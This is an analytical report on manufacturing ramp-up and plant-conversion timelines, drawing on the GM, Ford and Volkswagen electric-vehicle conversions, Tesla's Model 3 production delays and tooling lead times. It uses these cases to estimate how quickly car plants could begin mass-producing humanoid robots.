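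Finding the cause also reduces output at first, a trade-off that *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models mathematically. In a hypothetical example, a line starts 1,000 units a day, of which 600 are good. If engineers stop the line for two days of experiments and find a fix that raises the good units to 700 a day, the plant recovers the lost output by day 14. It ends up 8,600 good units ahead if 100 days of production remained when the experiments began, but 400 behind if only ten remained. Early experiments are more valuable because the fix then applies to more units.

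In the same model, running the line faster brings more defects, so it doesn't simply make up for the lost output. Defects are especially costly in a ramp. Bohn and Terwiesch point out in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that when a plant is short of capacity, a scrapped unit wastes materials, labour and capacity that the plant needed for a good unit.

### Why a robot would get less help

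Gopal and colleagues found that the two biggest factors in reducing launch losses are a flexible body shop, which can already handle a mix of products, and experience with the same platform. A plant with both could recover about $31 million per launch, or roughly 60 to 75 percent of the average loss. Parts carried over from the old model also help, because their tools already exist and their suppliers have already worked through the early production problems.

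A car plant making its first robot would have almost none of these advantages. Even a body shop that can handle many car models would be little help, because a robot has no car body. The plant would have no experience with the platform and could carry over few parts, such as fasteners, connectors and perhaps some electronics. Its staff's experience of running launches would help somewhat, but Gopal and colleagues found that what a plant learns from launching other products fades faster than what it learns about a platform.

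A humanoid would be easier to launch in some ways, because it is much smaller than a truck, needs no 45-tonne press tools and doesn't have to pass a car's crash tests. Only the first plant has to start from nothing. A second plant that copies it closely should get some of the advantage that Kansas City got from Dearborn and the second shift got from the first.

For that to work, the company has to keep the product and the process fairly stable. *The Copy Exactly Ramp-up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2003) shows mathematically that delaying process changes during a ramp-up can be best when the plant starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand is growing steeply and the product will soon be obsolete. All four conditions would probably apply to an early robot, so its maker would have to keep building the same flawed machine for a while, even with a better design ready.

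## How long does it take to convert a combustion-car plant to electric cars?

Car makers generally take two years or more from announcing a conversion to building the first saleable electric car. A plant that closes for the work builds no saleable vehicles for roughly one to two years. Converting a plant to make robots should be harder, because a humanoid has much less in common with a petrol car than an electric car does.

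### What crews replace and what they keep

The biggest change in final assembly comes at the "marriage", the station where workers join the painted body to the parts that drive the car. In a petrol car, those are mainly the engine and transmission. In WDET's *General Motors Reopens Detroit-Hamtramck Assembly Plant as Factory Zero*, Chelsea Zenk, quality director at GM's converted Factory Zero in Detroit, says workers there join the body to a battery and its motors instead, and calls this the only fundamental difference. Crews also remove the stations for fuel tanks, exhausts and engine fluids, and install equipment to lift heavy battery packs and test high-voltage connections.

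The battery affects the body shop too. It usually lies flat between the axles, so the car needs a different underbody, with its own dies and welding fixtures. The plant can keep its stamping presses and most of its paint shop. GM (2021) estimates that 80 percent of the assembly process is the same for electric and conventional cars.

The remaining 20 percent can still involve a lot of construction. At its Zwickau plant in eastern Germany, Volkswagen refurbished the body shop, paint shop and assembly line, adapted all the conveyors, and built 12 new buildings or parts of buildings. It also spent about €75 million extending the press shop. Fifty outside companies helped, and Volkswagen planned to reuse much of the old equipment, some of it at other plants. Retraining was a small job by comparison. Volkswagen's *After 116 years* reports 20,500 training days for 8,000 employees, or about two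 and a half days each.

Ford is changing much more at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which will make an electric pickup called the Fathom. *Ford casts 5,000 'unicastings' for Fathom EV truck in Tesla-style shift* (Lambert, 2026) reports that two large aluminium castings replace 146 parts. Workers will build the front, the rear and the battery floor on three separate lines, fit most of the components while access is still easy, and then join the three sections. Little of the old line suited this method, so Ford stripped the plant to its walls. A company converting a plant to make robots would probably have to do much the same.

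### Five conversions

| | Zwickau (Volkswagen) | Factory Zero (GM) | Cologne (Ford) | Louisville (Ford) | Orion (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 2017 | January 2020 | February 2021 | August 2025 | January 2022 |
| Last old vehicle | June 2020 | February 2020 | July 2023 | December 2025 | December 2023 |
| First saleable new vehicle | November 2019 | Late 2021 | June 2024 | Due later in 2027 | Petrol trucks due in early 2027 |
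| Full rate | Planned for 2021, not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not yet in production | Electric trucks cancelled |
| Cost | €1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $2 billion | About $2 billion | $4 billion planned |
| Jobs | 8,000 people retrained | 2,200 planned | Up to 1,000 cuts announced in 2025 | 2,200 kept | Over 3,000 planned |
| Old models made during the work? | Yes | No | Yes, for most of it | No | No |

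Volkswagen converted Zwickau's two production lines one at a time. Work on the first began in the summer of 2018, and series production of the ID.3 hatchback started about 16 months later. The second line kept making Golf estates until 26 June 2020, when the plant built its last combustion car (Kane, 2020, *Volkswagen Ends Production Of ICE Cars At Zwickau And Goes Electric*). According to Volkswagen Group's *The e-mobility revolution*, that line would start making electric cars at the end of the year, which allowed about six months for the refit. The much shorter schedule was reasonable because the crews had just converted the first line.

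GM had planned to close its Detroit-Hamtramck plant permanently, but agreed to keep it during talks with the United Auto Workers union in 2019. It announced the conversion in January 2020 and promised the first electric truck for late 2021, according to Michigan Public's *GM bringing all-electric plant, 2,200 jobs to Detroit-Hamtramck* (2020). The last Chevrolet Impala came off the line on 27 February 2020. GM had notified 814 workers of layoffs, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tombstone Date for Two Large GM Sedans Revealed* (2019). It expected the plant to stand idle for 12 to 18 months, according to MarkLines' *GM's last Chevrolet Impala just rolled off the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly line*.

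Workers were building pre-production trucks by the autumn of 2021. GM held its opening ceremony on 17 November, almost 21 months after the last Impala was built, and production for sale was about to begin. GM says it cut "manufacturing launch time" from two years to less than one, so the launch can explain only part of the 21 months. The pandemic, which shut American car plants for about two months in spring 2020, probably accounts for some of the rest.

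Factory Zero's output then climbed very slowly. GM delivered only 854 Hummer pickups in the United States in 2022, the plant's first full year. In July 2023 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that late deliveries from a supplier of automation equipment were holding back the assembly of battery modules.

In Cologne, Ford installed much of the new equipment while workers were still making the Fiesta. It opened the converted site in June 2023, built the last Fiesta in July, and planned to start making the electric Explorer later that year. It then postponed the launch to the summer of 2024 so that the car's battery would meet a new UN safety standard. The plant built no cars for sale for 11 months, and the battery delay caused about half of that gap.

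### Has Ford really converted Louisville in 8 to 10 months?

Denain and Rivière support their estimate of 6 to 10 months for retooling an American plant with one example, Ford's Louisville plant, which they write "converted from ICE [internal combustion engine] to EV production in 8–10 months". They published this on 22 April 2026, when the plant had been closed for only four months, so the figure can't be a measured conversion time.

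The figure was probably a planned duration. In 2025, before the closure, the local television station WDRB reported that the Louisville plant would shut for eight to 10 months and that the UAW expected 2,300 production workers to be laid off. Spectrum News (2025) also reported a closure of several months and quoted a union official who said Ford had not yet confirmed it.

Ford's own timetable is longer. Ford (2025) announced the project on 11 August 2025 and scheduled the truck's launch for 2027. In 2023, the company had already committed to building a new electric vehicle at Louisville. Production of the Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair ended in mid-December, according to InsideEVs. The rest of the schedule comes mainly from *Ford Fathom on Track* (Newcomb, 2026), an article on Ford's website.

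| Date | Event | Months since the last petrol car |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Crews have emptied the plant | 2 |
| August 2026 | Conversion still under way | 8 |
| November 2026 | First battery cells leave for Louisville, for prototypes | 11 |
| January to March 2027 | Prototype builds due to begin, with production-qualified parts | 13–15 |
| Later in 2027 | Trucks for customers due | 16–24 |

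Ford told InsideEVs on 13 August 2026 that it had converted its Louisville plant in less than a year, but said later that morning that the work was still going on. Kothari corrected the story, *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*, about an hour after it appeared. By then, crews had hauled away 25,000 tons of old equipment in more than 2,600 truckloads and poured 230,000 square feet of concrete, covering about 8 percent of the floor.

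As of early December 2026, Ford's Louisville plant has gone nearly a year without making a saleable vehicle. Ford (2026) announced on 18 November that its Michigan battery plant was sending the first cells to Louisville for prototypes. Ford has also made more than 5,000 castings, all of them for prototypes, according to Lee (2026) in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers*. In late September Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said "We haven't landed the plane on mass production". Johnson (2026), in *Ford's $30,000 Fathom EV pickup production launch faces uncertainty*, took this as a sign that the schedule might slip.

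The crews may well have finished the heavy construction in about ten months. But if Ford keeps to its schedule, 16 to 24 months will pass between the last petrol car and the first truck for a customer, around twice the figure Denain and Rivière cite.

Their range of 6 to 10 months is more plausible for refitting a line when the product and its tools are nearly ready. Volkswagen's schedule for the second line at Zwickau falls within that range, and GM's plan for its plant in Kansas City, Kansas, roughly fits it too. Fortune (2024) reported that GM would stop making its last existing model there in January 2025 and begin building a new version of the electric Chevrolet Bolt late that year, after a $390 million retooling. GM had built the previous Bolt for about seven years, so it knew the product well.

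But Denain and Rivière apply the range to the whole delay before new capacity comes online. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, as they assume, converted American plants would be working by the second half of 2028. A two-year delay would leave those plants one year of production before the forecast ends in 2030. Their world total would fall by less, because they expect China to build new factories quickly and the supply of reducers to limit output anyway.

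*AI 2027* also looks more demanding when compared with this record. Its slowdown ending allows roughly five months from the first factory purchases to mass production, about a fifth of the two years needed to reach the first saleable car. Those two years don't include the ramp-up in production that follows.

### Is a new plant faster?

Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière give a shorter time for China, 6 to 9 months, but they assume unlimited money. GM says a new assembly plant can take up to four years from choosing the site to building vehicles, including planning.

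GM converted Factory Zero less than two years after announcing the project, which by its own figures saved up to half the time a new plant would have taken. GM also says the conversion needed two-thirds of the capital a new plant would have. The conversion cost $2.2 billion, which implies that a new plant would have cost about $3.3 billion, or $1.1 billion more.

An existing building saves less time than one might expect, partly because crews have to empty it first. This took about two months at Louisville. In China, building a whole new factory on bare ground usually takes about a year, less time than GM took to get Factory Zero back into production. The Chinese figures may leave out some design work and equipment orders, but GM also did some of that before it stopped building the Impala. Having suppliers and experienced contractors nearby probably matters more than having a building.

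If ordinary Chinese managers can get a new factory running in a year, there is no obvious physical reason a conversion must take two, so the American and German examples are limited evidence of how fast a conversion could be. To convert a plant quickly in the West, though, a company would need to match the Chinese supply chain as well as the Chinese schedule.

### Slow work or too few buyers?

GM's Orion plant in Michigan has gone longest without making a saleable vehicle, but this has little to do with how fast crews can work. The plant was already making the electric Bolt in January 2022, when GM announced that it would convert the plant to build electric pickups from 2024. In October 2023 GM postponed production to late 2025, saying that it wanted to match its spending to demand and improve the trucks' engineering to make them more profitable. It later postponed production again, to mid-2026.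 In June 2025, as Congress prepared to end the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, GM decided to build petrol pickups and large SUVs there instead.

The three years between the last Bolt and the first petrol truck are mostly due to GM changing its plans, so the time from its final decision is a better guide to how long conversion takes. GM allowed about a year and a half from that decision to the start of production, even though it already made similar petrol trucks elsewhere, they were among its most profitable products, and Orion had no current production to interrupt.

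Weak demand is also much of the reason the other plants have stayed below full rate. *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reports that GM kept Factory Zero idle until mid-April 2026 because too few people were buying its trucks. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that 1,300 of the plant's workers were still laid off in June. Zwickau has never made the 330,000 cars a year that Volkswagen planned for, and Ford moved Cologne to a single shift in January 2026. Weak demand wouldn't slow a robot maker with more orders than it could fill, but problems like the late automation equipment at Factory Zero and the battery problem at Cologne would, because they held up cars that the companies were trying to build.

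Weak demand for the old model can also lengthen a conversion. Sales of the Escape had been falling for years before Ford closed Louisville, so each idle week cost the company little. Ford had much more reason to hurry at Dearborn in 2014, when it was losing production of thousands of F-150s a week. A company that expected huge profits from robots would probably close a plant for less time than Ford has closed Louisville. It could order the equipment and test the process before stopping the old line, but it would still have to wait for the equipment to arrive.

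## Why did Tesla's Model 3 reach its target rate late?

Tesla promised to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 and first did so in the last week of June 2018, six months late. The main cause was automated equipment that didn't work properly, and Tesla found most of the faults only when it tried to run the equipment at speed. Weak demand didn't cause the delay, as customers held 455,000 reservations in August 2017, Tesla (2018) later reported. That makes the case easier to interpret than the electric-car conversions, where demand was weak. The case is also relevant because Tesla is now converting a car line to build humanoids.

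The Model 3 was Tesla's first mass-market car. Tesla made the car's battery packs and drive units at its Gigafactory in Nevada, and welded and assembled the cars on new lines at its existing factory in Fremont, California.

### Promised and actual output

Tesla started production on schedule, in July 2017, so the whole delay came while it was increasing output. In August, Tesla (2017) told shareholders to expect just over 1,500 cars in the third quarter, 5,000 a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. It built 260 in the third quarter (Korosec, 2017, *Tesla Model 3 Production Is 84% Lower Than What Elon Musk Promised*). The July start date also makes Tesla look slightly more prepared than it was. Workers reportedly put some portions of the early cars together by hand because the automated line was incomplete (Morris, 2017, *Tesla Model 3 ‘Bottlenecks’ Left Some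 Portions to Be Assembled by Hand*).

In November, Tesla postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week to late March 2018. By February, Tesla (2018) was aiming for 2,500 a week by the end of March and 5,000 by the end of June.

| Quarter | Weekly target | Average per week | Best rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | About 115 (1,500 cars in the quarter) | 20 | None |
| Q4 2017 | 5,000 by the end of December | About 120 (deliveries) | Just over 1,000 |
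| Q1 2018 | 5,000 by late March, later cut to 2,500 | 750 | Just over 2,000 |
| Q2 2018 | 5,000 by the end of June | 2,200 | 5,031 |
| Q3 2018 | 6,000 by late August | 4,100 | 5,300 |
| Q4 2018 | No new weekly target | About 4,900 (deliveries) | None |

The averages are quarterly totals divided by 13 weeks, and they are lower than the best rates. Tesla calculated its rate of "over 1,000" a week from the last few days of 2017, according to Electrek's *Tesla says Model 3 production rate at ‘over 1,000 per week’* (2018), but it averaged only 750 a week over the next three months.

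Tesla (2018) reported building 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June 2018, which Morris (2018) still called a near miss. Tesla repeated that rate several times in July, but it built only about 53,000 Model 3s in the third quarter (Reints, 2018), an average of 4,100 a week, or 4,300 excluding planned shutdowns. In the fourth quarter it delivered 63,359, or about 4,900 a week. Tesla could therefore reach 5,000 a week from the end of June, but its quarterly average was probably still just below that at the end of the year.

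Because of the delay, Tesla built about 38,000 Model 3s in the first half of 2018. At 5,000 a week from the start of January, it would have built 130,000.

But Tesla was late partly because it set such a short schedule. It planned to go from the first car to the full rate in about five months, and took nearly twelve to reach 5,000 cars for a single week. Ford, which had been building trucks for generations, needed about seven months to go from first shipments of the aluminium F-150 to full production. Tesla was slow, but less unusual than its missed target suggests.

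### The battery-module line

Each Model 3 battery pack has four modules, or blocks of cells, in an aluminium case. In November 2017, Tesla (2017) identified the module line at the Gigafactory as its main constraint. The stamping, paint, seat and drive-unit lines had each reached rates of more than 1,000 cars a week in short bursts, while body welding, pack assembly and final assembly had reached about 500. Tesla had averaged 20 finished cars a week in the previous quarter because it couldn't finish cars without battery modules.

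The module line had four zones, and outside companies had supplied key parts of the first two. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told analysts on the *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call* (2018) that these two zones "flat out didn't work", although the suppliers had promised they would. Musk also blamed complacency. Tesla had made battery modules since its earliest days and thought it understood them, so it paid more attention to other things.

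The worst problems were in the second zone. Engineers rewrote all of its software in four weeks, work that Musk estimated at 20 to 30 person-years on Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017). They also had to redo many of its mechanical and electrical parts, which he said would take much longer because the parts had to be made and installed. The repair took about seven months, from early October 2017, when Musk says he realised how bad the problems were, to early May 2018. An AI that did the software rewrite in an afternoon would therefore have saved four weeks at most.

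Workers couldn't easily take over from the broken machines. When Tesla fell behind on its older cars, the Model S and Model X, it could add people to the line because people did more of the work. The Model 3's module line was a single tightly connected machine with no good place for a person to stand. Workers did bypass some stations by doing the work by hand, but this was slow. Musk compared the result to a spreadsheet in which someone has to work out a couple of the cells on paper.

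To solve this, Tesla built additional lines from small automated stations, with workers carrying material between them. By February 2018, one of these semi-automatic lines was outproducing the three fully automatic ones. In early May, Tesla (2018) told shareholders that several such lines and improvements to the original ones had largely removed the bottleneck.

Meanwhile, Tesla's German automation subsidiary, Grohmann, was building a replacement for the first two zones. Musk said a system of this size would normally take about 18 months to develop, and that Tesla was trying to do it in six to nine. The line was running in Germany by February, and he expected it in Nevada in March. In late May, Reuters reported that Tesla had flown in six planeloads of robots and equipment (*Tesla flies in new battery production line for Gigafactory*, The Daily Star). Air freight is so expensive that car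 makers almost never use it for a production line. Grohmann's engineers still had to install the equipment, and it wasn't clear when it would be ready, according to electrive's *Tesla flies in battery production line from Grohmann* (2018).

By then Tesla hardly needed the German line to reach the target. At the start of May, it had said that it expected to make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week before the line was in place, and that the line's main benefit would be lower costs. People carrying parts between small machines probably did much more to get Tesla to 5,000 a week than the airlift, which is the best-known part of the rescue.

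Automation also stopped the line at the next stage, where Tesla built modules into packs. Musk said on Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that a robot with a vision system was supposed to place fibreglass mats on top of each pack, but it often failed to pick up a mat or put it in a random place. Engineers had spent months automating this step before Musk asked whether the car needed the mats at all. Tesla tested a car without them, found that they made no difference to cabin noise, and dropped both the mats and the step that installed them.

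### The conveyors and the final assembly line

Once Tesla had more modules, other parts of the factory began to limit production. Musk had predicted this in February. He expected the module repairs to raise output to between 2,000 and 2,500 cars a week, after which the automated system that carried parts around the Fremont factory would become the limit. He thought this system was probably the most sophisticated in the world, with very complex software, and said it appeared to be on track.

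About two months later, Tesla had got rid of its conveyor network, Musk said in a television interview quoted by Business Standard: "We had this crazy, complex network of conveyor belts, and it wasn't working." Tesla told shareholders in May that it had gone back to manual or semi-automated methods for part of its material flow.

Final assembly was the last big obstacle. In August, Tesla (2018) explained that it had designed its main assembly line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars. The lifters broke down fairly often, and because Tesla had packed the line so densely, the breakdowns made the ramp far more complicated than it had expected.

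Many fairly reliable machines can make an unreliable line. Suppose a line needs *n* machines, each works a fraction *p* of the time, they fail independently, and any failure stops the line. The line then runs a fraction *pⁿ* of the time. With 200 machines that each work 99.5 percent of the time, it runs only 37 percent of the time. To reach 82 percent, each machine has to work 99.9 percent of the time, which means cutting its downtime by four-fifths. Real lines do better than this because they keep small stocks of parts between stations, so one station can keep working while technicians fix another, but a very dense line has less room for those stocks.

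Tesla supplemented its GA3 assembly line by building a second one, GA4, under a tent outside the factory. The new line had much the same layout as Tesla's older Model S and X line. Musk credited GA4 with 20 percent of the Model 3s built in the record week, according to The Truth About Cars' *One Hell of a Ramp* (2018). That is about 1,000 cars, so without GA4 Tesla would have built about 4,000 and missed its target again.

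Tesla says it realised during the second quarter that GA3 would probably become a constraint, and GA4 was building cars by the end of that quarter, less than three months later. Tesla could get the new line working this quickly partly because the Model 3 needed fewer than 50 assembly steps, about 70 percent fewer than usual by Tesla's count, and partly because it already knew how to run a line of this kind. GA3 took longer to fix. At the start of August it had still not reached 5,000 cars a week, though Tesla expected it to do so "very soon".

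Much of the delay came from Tesla finding its production problems one after another, when it might have worked on them all at once. By November 2017, final assembly had briefly run at 500 cars a week, and Tesla told shareholders that month that none of its production processes had a fundamental problem. But the module line was supplying parts for only a few hundred cars a week, so Tesla couldn't easily see what would go wrong at 4,000. Each repair raised output enough to expose the next weak point.

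Tesla also paused production for repairs. It planned about ten days of downtime in the second quarter of 2018, including a stop in April. Changeover downtime, which people usually associate with retooling, was a very small part of the year Tesla took to reach its target.

### The tests that Tesla skipped

Before the launch, Tesla decided to skip the usual test builds with cheap temporary tools and order the permanent ones straight away, according to a Reuters report in *Tesla's Big Model 3 Bet Is Riding on This Risky Strategy* (Toh, 2017). Industry experts warned at the time that permanent equipment is expensive to fix or replace.

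Tesla had reasonable grounds for the decision. A person familiar with it told Reuters that temporary tools had helped little with the Model X in 2015, because Tesla had to order the permanent tools before it could use what it had learned. Tesla had also bought a toolmaker in Michigan and could make major equipment 30 percent faster. Musk planned to rely more on computer simulation. Audi had already simulated an entire new plant in Mexico and said this let it start production 30 percent sooner than usual. An Audi executive who worked on that launch had since become Tesla's head of production.

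The evidence that this shortcut caused the delay is weak. Temporary tools mainly help manufacturers check whether parts have the right shape, such as whether a door fits its opening. Stamping was one of the stages that ran well in November 2017. Tesla's big failures were in the machines that joined, moved and delivered parts, and a temporary die wouldn't have revealed faults in those machines.

Running the finished equipment at full speed well before Tesla needed it would have been a more useful test. Green Car Reports notes that most car makers build and test their final equipment far enough ahead to avoid last-minute fixes like the airlift. Tesla relied on its suppliers' assurances about the module line and didn't find out how bad the second zone was until production had started. It was more careful with the replacement, which it ran in Germany before shipping.

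### Musk's verdict

On 13 April 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reports that he also blamed the automation for months of "production hell". He gave a slightly different explanation in a television interview, saying that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once and should have introduced it in stages (TechRepublic, *Tesla Model 3 robotic ’production hell’ highlights danger of automating too quickly*).

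The second version fits the evidence better. Tesla told shareholders in May that automation had worked very well in body welding, drive-unit production and most of general assembly, and that the manual steps were temporary. Stamping, welding, paint and pack assembly were still highly automated when Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week. Some of the automation would have been a bad idea even if Tesla had introduced it slowly, like the mat robot, whose technicians cost more than workers would have. But much of it might have worked if Tesla had added it to a line that was already running.

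Tesla's labour figures also suggest that it reached 5,000 cars a week partly by adding a lot of extra workers. Tesla (2019) reported that labour hours per Model 3 fell by about 65 percent in the second half of 2018, while the total number of Model 3s built nearly quadrupled. On a learning curve that cuts labour per car by 20 percent with each doubling of total output, hours per car would have fallen by only about a third. Much of the rest of the fall probably came from removing extra labour that Tesla had added to meet the deadline.

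### Was Tesla just inexperienced?

The Model 3 launch was unusual, so its lessons may not generalise far. Five years before the ramp, Tesla had delivered only 2,500 cars in total, and in 2017 it was on course for about 100,000. Established car makers would be unlikely to make a launch depend on an untried parts conveyor. Tesla was also trying to build an assembly system that Musk hoped would be faster and more automated than anyone else's, which is harder than a normal launch. Reuters judged in November 2019 that he had so far failed, in an article BusinessWorld carried as *German automation talent powers Musk’s decision to move battery plant to Europe*.

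Tesla's second Model 3 factory, in Shanghai, went much faster. When Tesla announced the plant in July 2018, it expected the first cars in about three years. Construction began in January 2019 and, according to Denain and Rivière, trial production started eight months later, about 14 months after the announcement. Tesla attributed the speed to a radically simpler layout than Fremont's, and expected to spend less than half as much per unit of capacity. It also expected a faster ramp for the Model Y, a larger car that was to share about 75 percent of its parts with the Model 3. In early 2019, Tesla planned to start tooling for the Model Y that year and reach volume production by the end of 2020.

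Tesla had built electric cars for years before the Model 3, but it still failed at battery modules, the part it thought it knew best. Shanghai benefited from experience with the same product, since it was making a car whose production problems Tesla had already spent a year solving. A car company building its first humanoid would be closer to Tesla in 2017 than to Shanghai. Its staff would know how to launch a car, which should save them from some of Tesla's mistakes, but they would be new to assembling robot joints and hands.

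More money or urgency would not necessarily have helped much, because Tesla couldn't pay to fix faults that nobody had found yet. It had $3.5 billion in cash in the autumn of 2017 and spent $3.4 billion on plant and equipment that year. Musk moved to the Gigafactory and helped diagnose robot calibration faults at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Tesla also bought planeloads of equipment and an extra assembly line, which probably did shorten the delay once it knew what was wrong.

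The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows four or five months between the first factory purchases and mass production. Tesla originally planned to spend about that long just increasing output on lines it had already built, and it took more than twice as long as planned. A robot maker could avoid some of this delay by running each machine at full speed before installing it, and by staffing simple stations with people at first and automating those stations later. The robots would initially cost more to build, but the early ones would probably arrive months sooner.

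## How long do dies, moulds, machine tools and automation cells take to arrive?

A small stamping die usually takes two to six months to arrive, a specialised gear machine up to about a year, and a large custom assembly line around 18 months unless the buyer rushes it. A company can order all of these at once, so the total wait depends on the slowest items. For a car plant switching to robots, those are probably the grinding machines and assembly cells, because the slowest dies are for car bodies, which robots don't have.

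### Dies and moulds

Diemaking has long been the bottleneck in metal forming, according to The Fabricator's *Accelerating diemaking*. Engineers first simulate how the sheet will stretch, where it might tear and how many steps the press needs. The customer then usually has to approve the result. In its *Die Design & Build Standards* (2025), the car-parts company Camaco asks its toolmakers for the complete design at this stage.

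A foundry casts the iron body of a large die, which adds weeks to delivery. Toolmakers then machine the body, harden the surfaces that wear and fit the die's two halves together by hand. They cut smaller dies directly from steel blocks.

The die then goes into a press for tryout. Sheet metal springs back a little when the press opens, so the die has to bend it past the intended shape. For example, if a bracket needs a 90-degree bend and the metal springs back by 3 degrees, the die has to bend it to about 93. Simulation gives a good first estimate, but springback varies with the strength and thickness of the steel, so toolmakers press a part, measure it, recut the die and try again.

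Keats, an American stamping company, gives a typical range of 8 to 24 weeks for tooling in *What are the typical lead times for receiving custom metal stamping parts*. Late changes to the part and a busy toolroom add to this, and so can a customer who resists the die shop's advice. The Fabricator describes a shop that spends 65 percent of the project on engineering, mostly trying to make a part that can't be made in the six steps the customer wants. The customer finally accepts the larger bend radii the shop had recommended, and the die is six weeks late.

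An injection mould is a pair of steel blocks with a cavity in the shape of the plastic part. Toolmakers mill the cavity, cut its sharp corners with electric sparks, and drill channels for cooling water. The first parts often warp or sink as they cool. Toolmakers can correct this fairly easily by removing steel, but adding steel means welding, so they tend to leave the cavity slightly too small at first.

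Die-casting dies work in a similar way but have to withstand molten aluminium at over 600°C thousands of times. They need tougher steel, heat treatment and more careful cooling, so they generally take longer to make than plastic moulds of the same size.

### Machine tools

Machine tools cut or grind metal into parts. Their builders start with a heavy bed, often of cast iron, which they heat-treat so it won't slowly warp. They then add guideways, a spindle and electronic controls, many of which come from other companies. Dealers often have standard milling machines in stock.

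Gear and thread grinders usually take longer. They shape hardened steel to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and the builder often sets up each machine for the customer's part and grinds a test batch before shipping it. Klingelnberg, EMAG and Junker in Europe, Gleason in the United States and Nachi-Fujikoshi in Japan make these machines. Nachi-Fujikoshi warns that at least some of its thread grinders count as a strategic resource under trade restrictions, so exporting one may require a licence, which would add to the wait.

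Order backlogs give a rough idea of delivery times. Klingelnberg's *Presentation for Analysts and Investors* (2026) reports €86.0 million of unfilled orders in its cylindrical-gear business at the end of March 2026, against €96.9 million of sales in the previous year. At that pace, the orders would take 10.6 months to fill. The whole company's backlog would take 7 months. These are averages, and some customers ask for late delivery, so a new buyer might wait more or less time.

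Klingelnberg's order backlog is shrinking. Two years earlier, its cylindrical-gear backlog was worth almost 17 months of sales. German exports of grinding machines also fell by 25 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Springer Professional. In April 2026, EMAG advertised a gear grinder in Gear Technology that was ready to ship from its American stock. EMAG's *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast* lists the same model for making the planetary gears in humanoids' joints. A company that needed only a few of these machines could have received them almost immediately.

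The rest of the machine-tool industry is booming. Japanese builders took a record ¥223.2 billion of orders in September 2026, 60 percent more than a year earlier (Tokuda, 2026, Toyo Keizai). Growth slowed to 42.5 percent in October (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%*). American orders passed $3.4 billion in the first half of the year, the most for any first half this century (Brooks, 2026, *Machine Tool Demand is Booming*), and topped $1 billion in September (American Machinist, 2026, *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September*).

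Tokuda attributes the boom mainly to AI data centres, chip-making equipment, aerospace, shipbuilding and energy, rather than to car makers. Building AI infrastructure is therefore already competing with future robot makers for machine tools.

It may also slow the grinder makers, because they need many of the same parts as other builders. Tokuda lists longer delivery times caused by parts shortages among the industry's main problems. In China, builders have been short of Japanese electronic controls from Fanuc and Mitsubishi since April 2026, and analysts at Zhongtai Securities don't expect the shortage to end soon, according to the financial site CFi (2026). A Suzhou maker of circuit-board drilling machines said in October that it had orders into the second quarter of 2027.

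A sudden rush to build robots could quickly fill grinder makers' order books again. If a builder with 10.6 months of work receives the same amount in new orders, the next customer waits about 21 months unless the builder expands. A customer could pay to go first, but others would then wait longer.

### Automation cells

An automation cell is a group of industrial robots, fixtures, sensors and controls that does one production step. The robots are standard products. Most of the delay comes from the rest of the cell, which the supplier designs for one product and usually builds only once.

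The supplier assembles the cell in its own hall and runs it with real parts until it meets the agreed speed and reject rate. Engineers call this the factory acceptance test. The supplier then takes the cell apart, ships it, rebuilds it at the customer's plant and tests it again, because the floor, power supply and neighbouring machines are different there. The first test needs parts from the production tools, so a late die can delay a cell that is otherwise finished.

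Companies can already order whole lines for robot parts. GROB offers modular lines for actuators and other components, and helps develop the process (*Solutions for humanoid robots*). Modules that a supplier has built before should take less time than a fully custom line. Tesla's replacement battery-module line would normally have taken 18 months to develop, which is a useful upper figure.

| Equipment | Date | Usual wait | Fastest case | Basis |
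|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping dies, Keats | Undated | 8–24 weeks | 8 weeks | Company's typical range |
| Cylindrical-gear machines, Klingelnberg | March 2026 | About 10.6 months | None given | Backlog divided by yearly sales |
| Gear grinder, EMAG | April 2026 | None given | Ready to ship | American stock |
| Circuit-board drilling machines, China | October 2026 | About 5–8 months | None given | One company's order book |
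| Battery-module line, Tesla | 2017–18 | 18 months | 6–9 months planned | Musk's estimates of development time |

### What a robot plant needs more of

A robot plant can skip the car-body tools and the paint shop, which are among the most expensive equipment and the slowest to arrive. Abis Mould's *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?* (2026) gives a price of $15,000 to $80,000 for a standard progressive die, which does several steps as a metal strip moves through it. Dies for bonnets, wings and door skins start at $200,000.

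But the plant or its suppliers need more small moulds, assembly cells, test rigs and especially grinders. Wuzhou Xinchun (2025), a Chinese bearing maker, gave the Shanghai Stock Exchange an itemised list of equipment for a factory that would make screws and bearings for 70,000 humanoids a year. The list includes 447 grinders for the robot parts, or 6.4 for every thousand robots a year, and 206 of them are for planetary roller screws. Each robot has 14 of these screws, so if a grinder runs 6,000 hours a year, each screw takes about an hour and a quarter of grinding.

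At this ratio, making the 100,000 robots a month that *AI 2027* projects from a tenth of American car factories would take about 7,700 grinders, and making a million a month would take about 77,000. Neither figure includes grinders for reducers, though robots with fewer screws than Wuzhou assumes would require fewer grinders.

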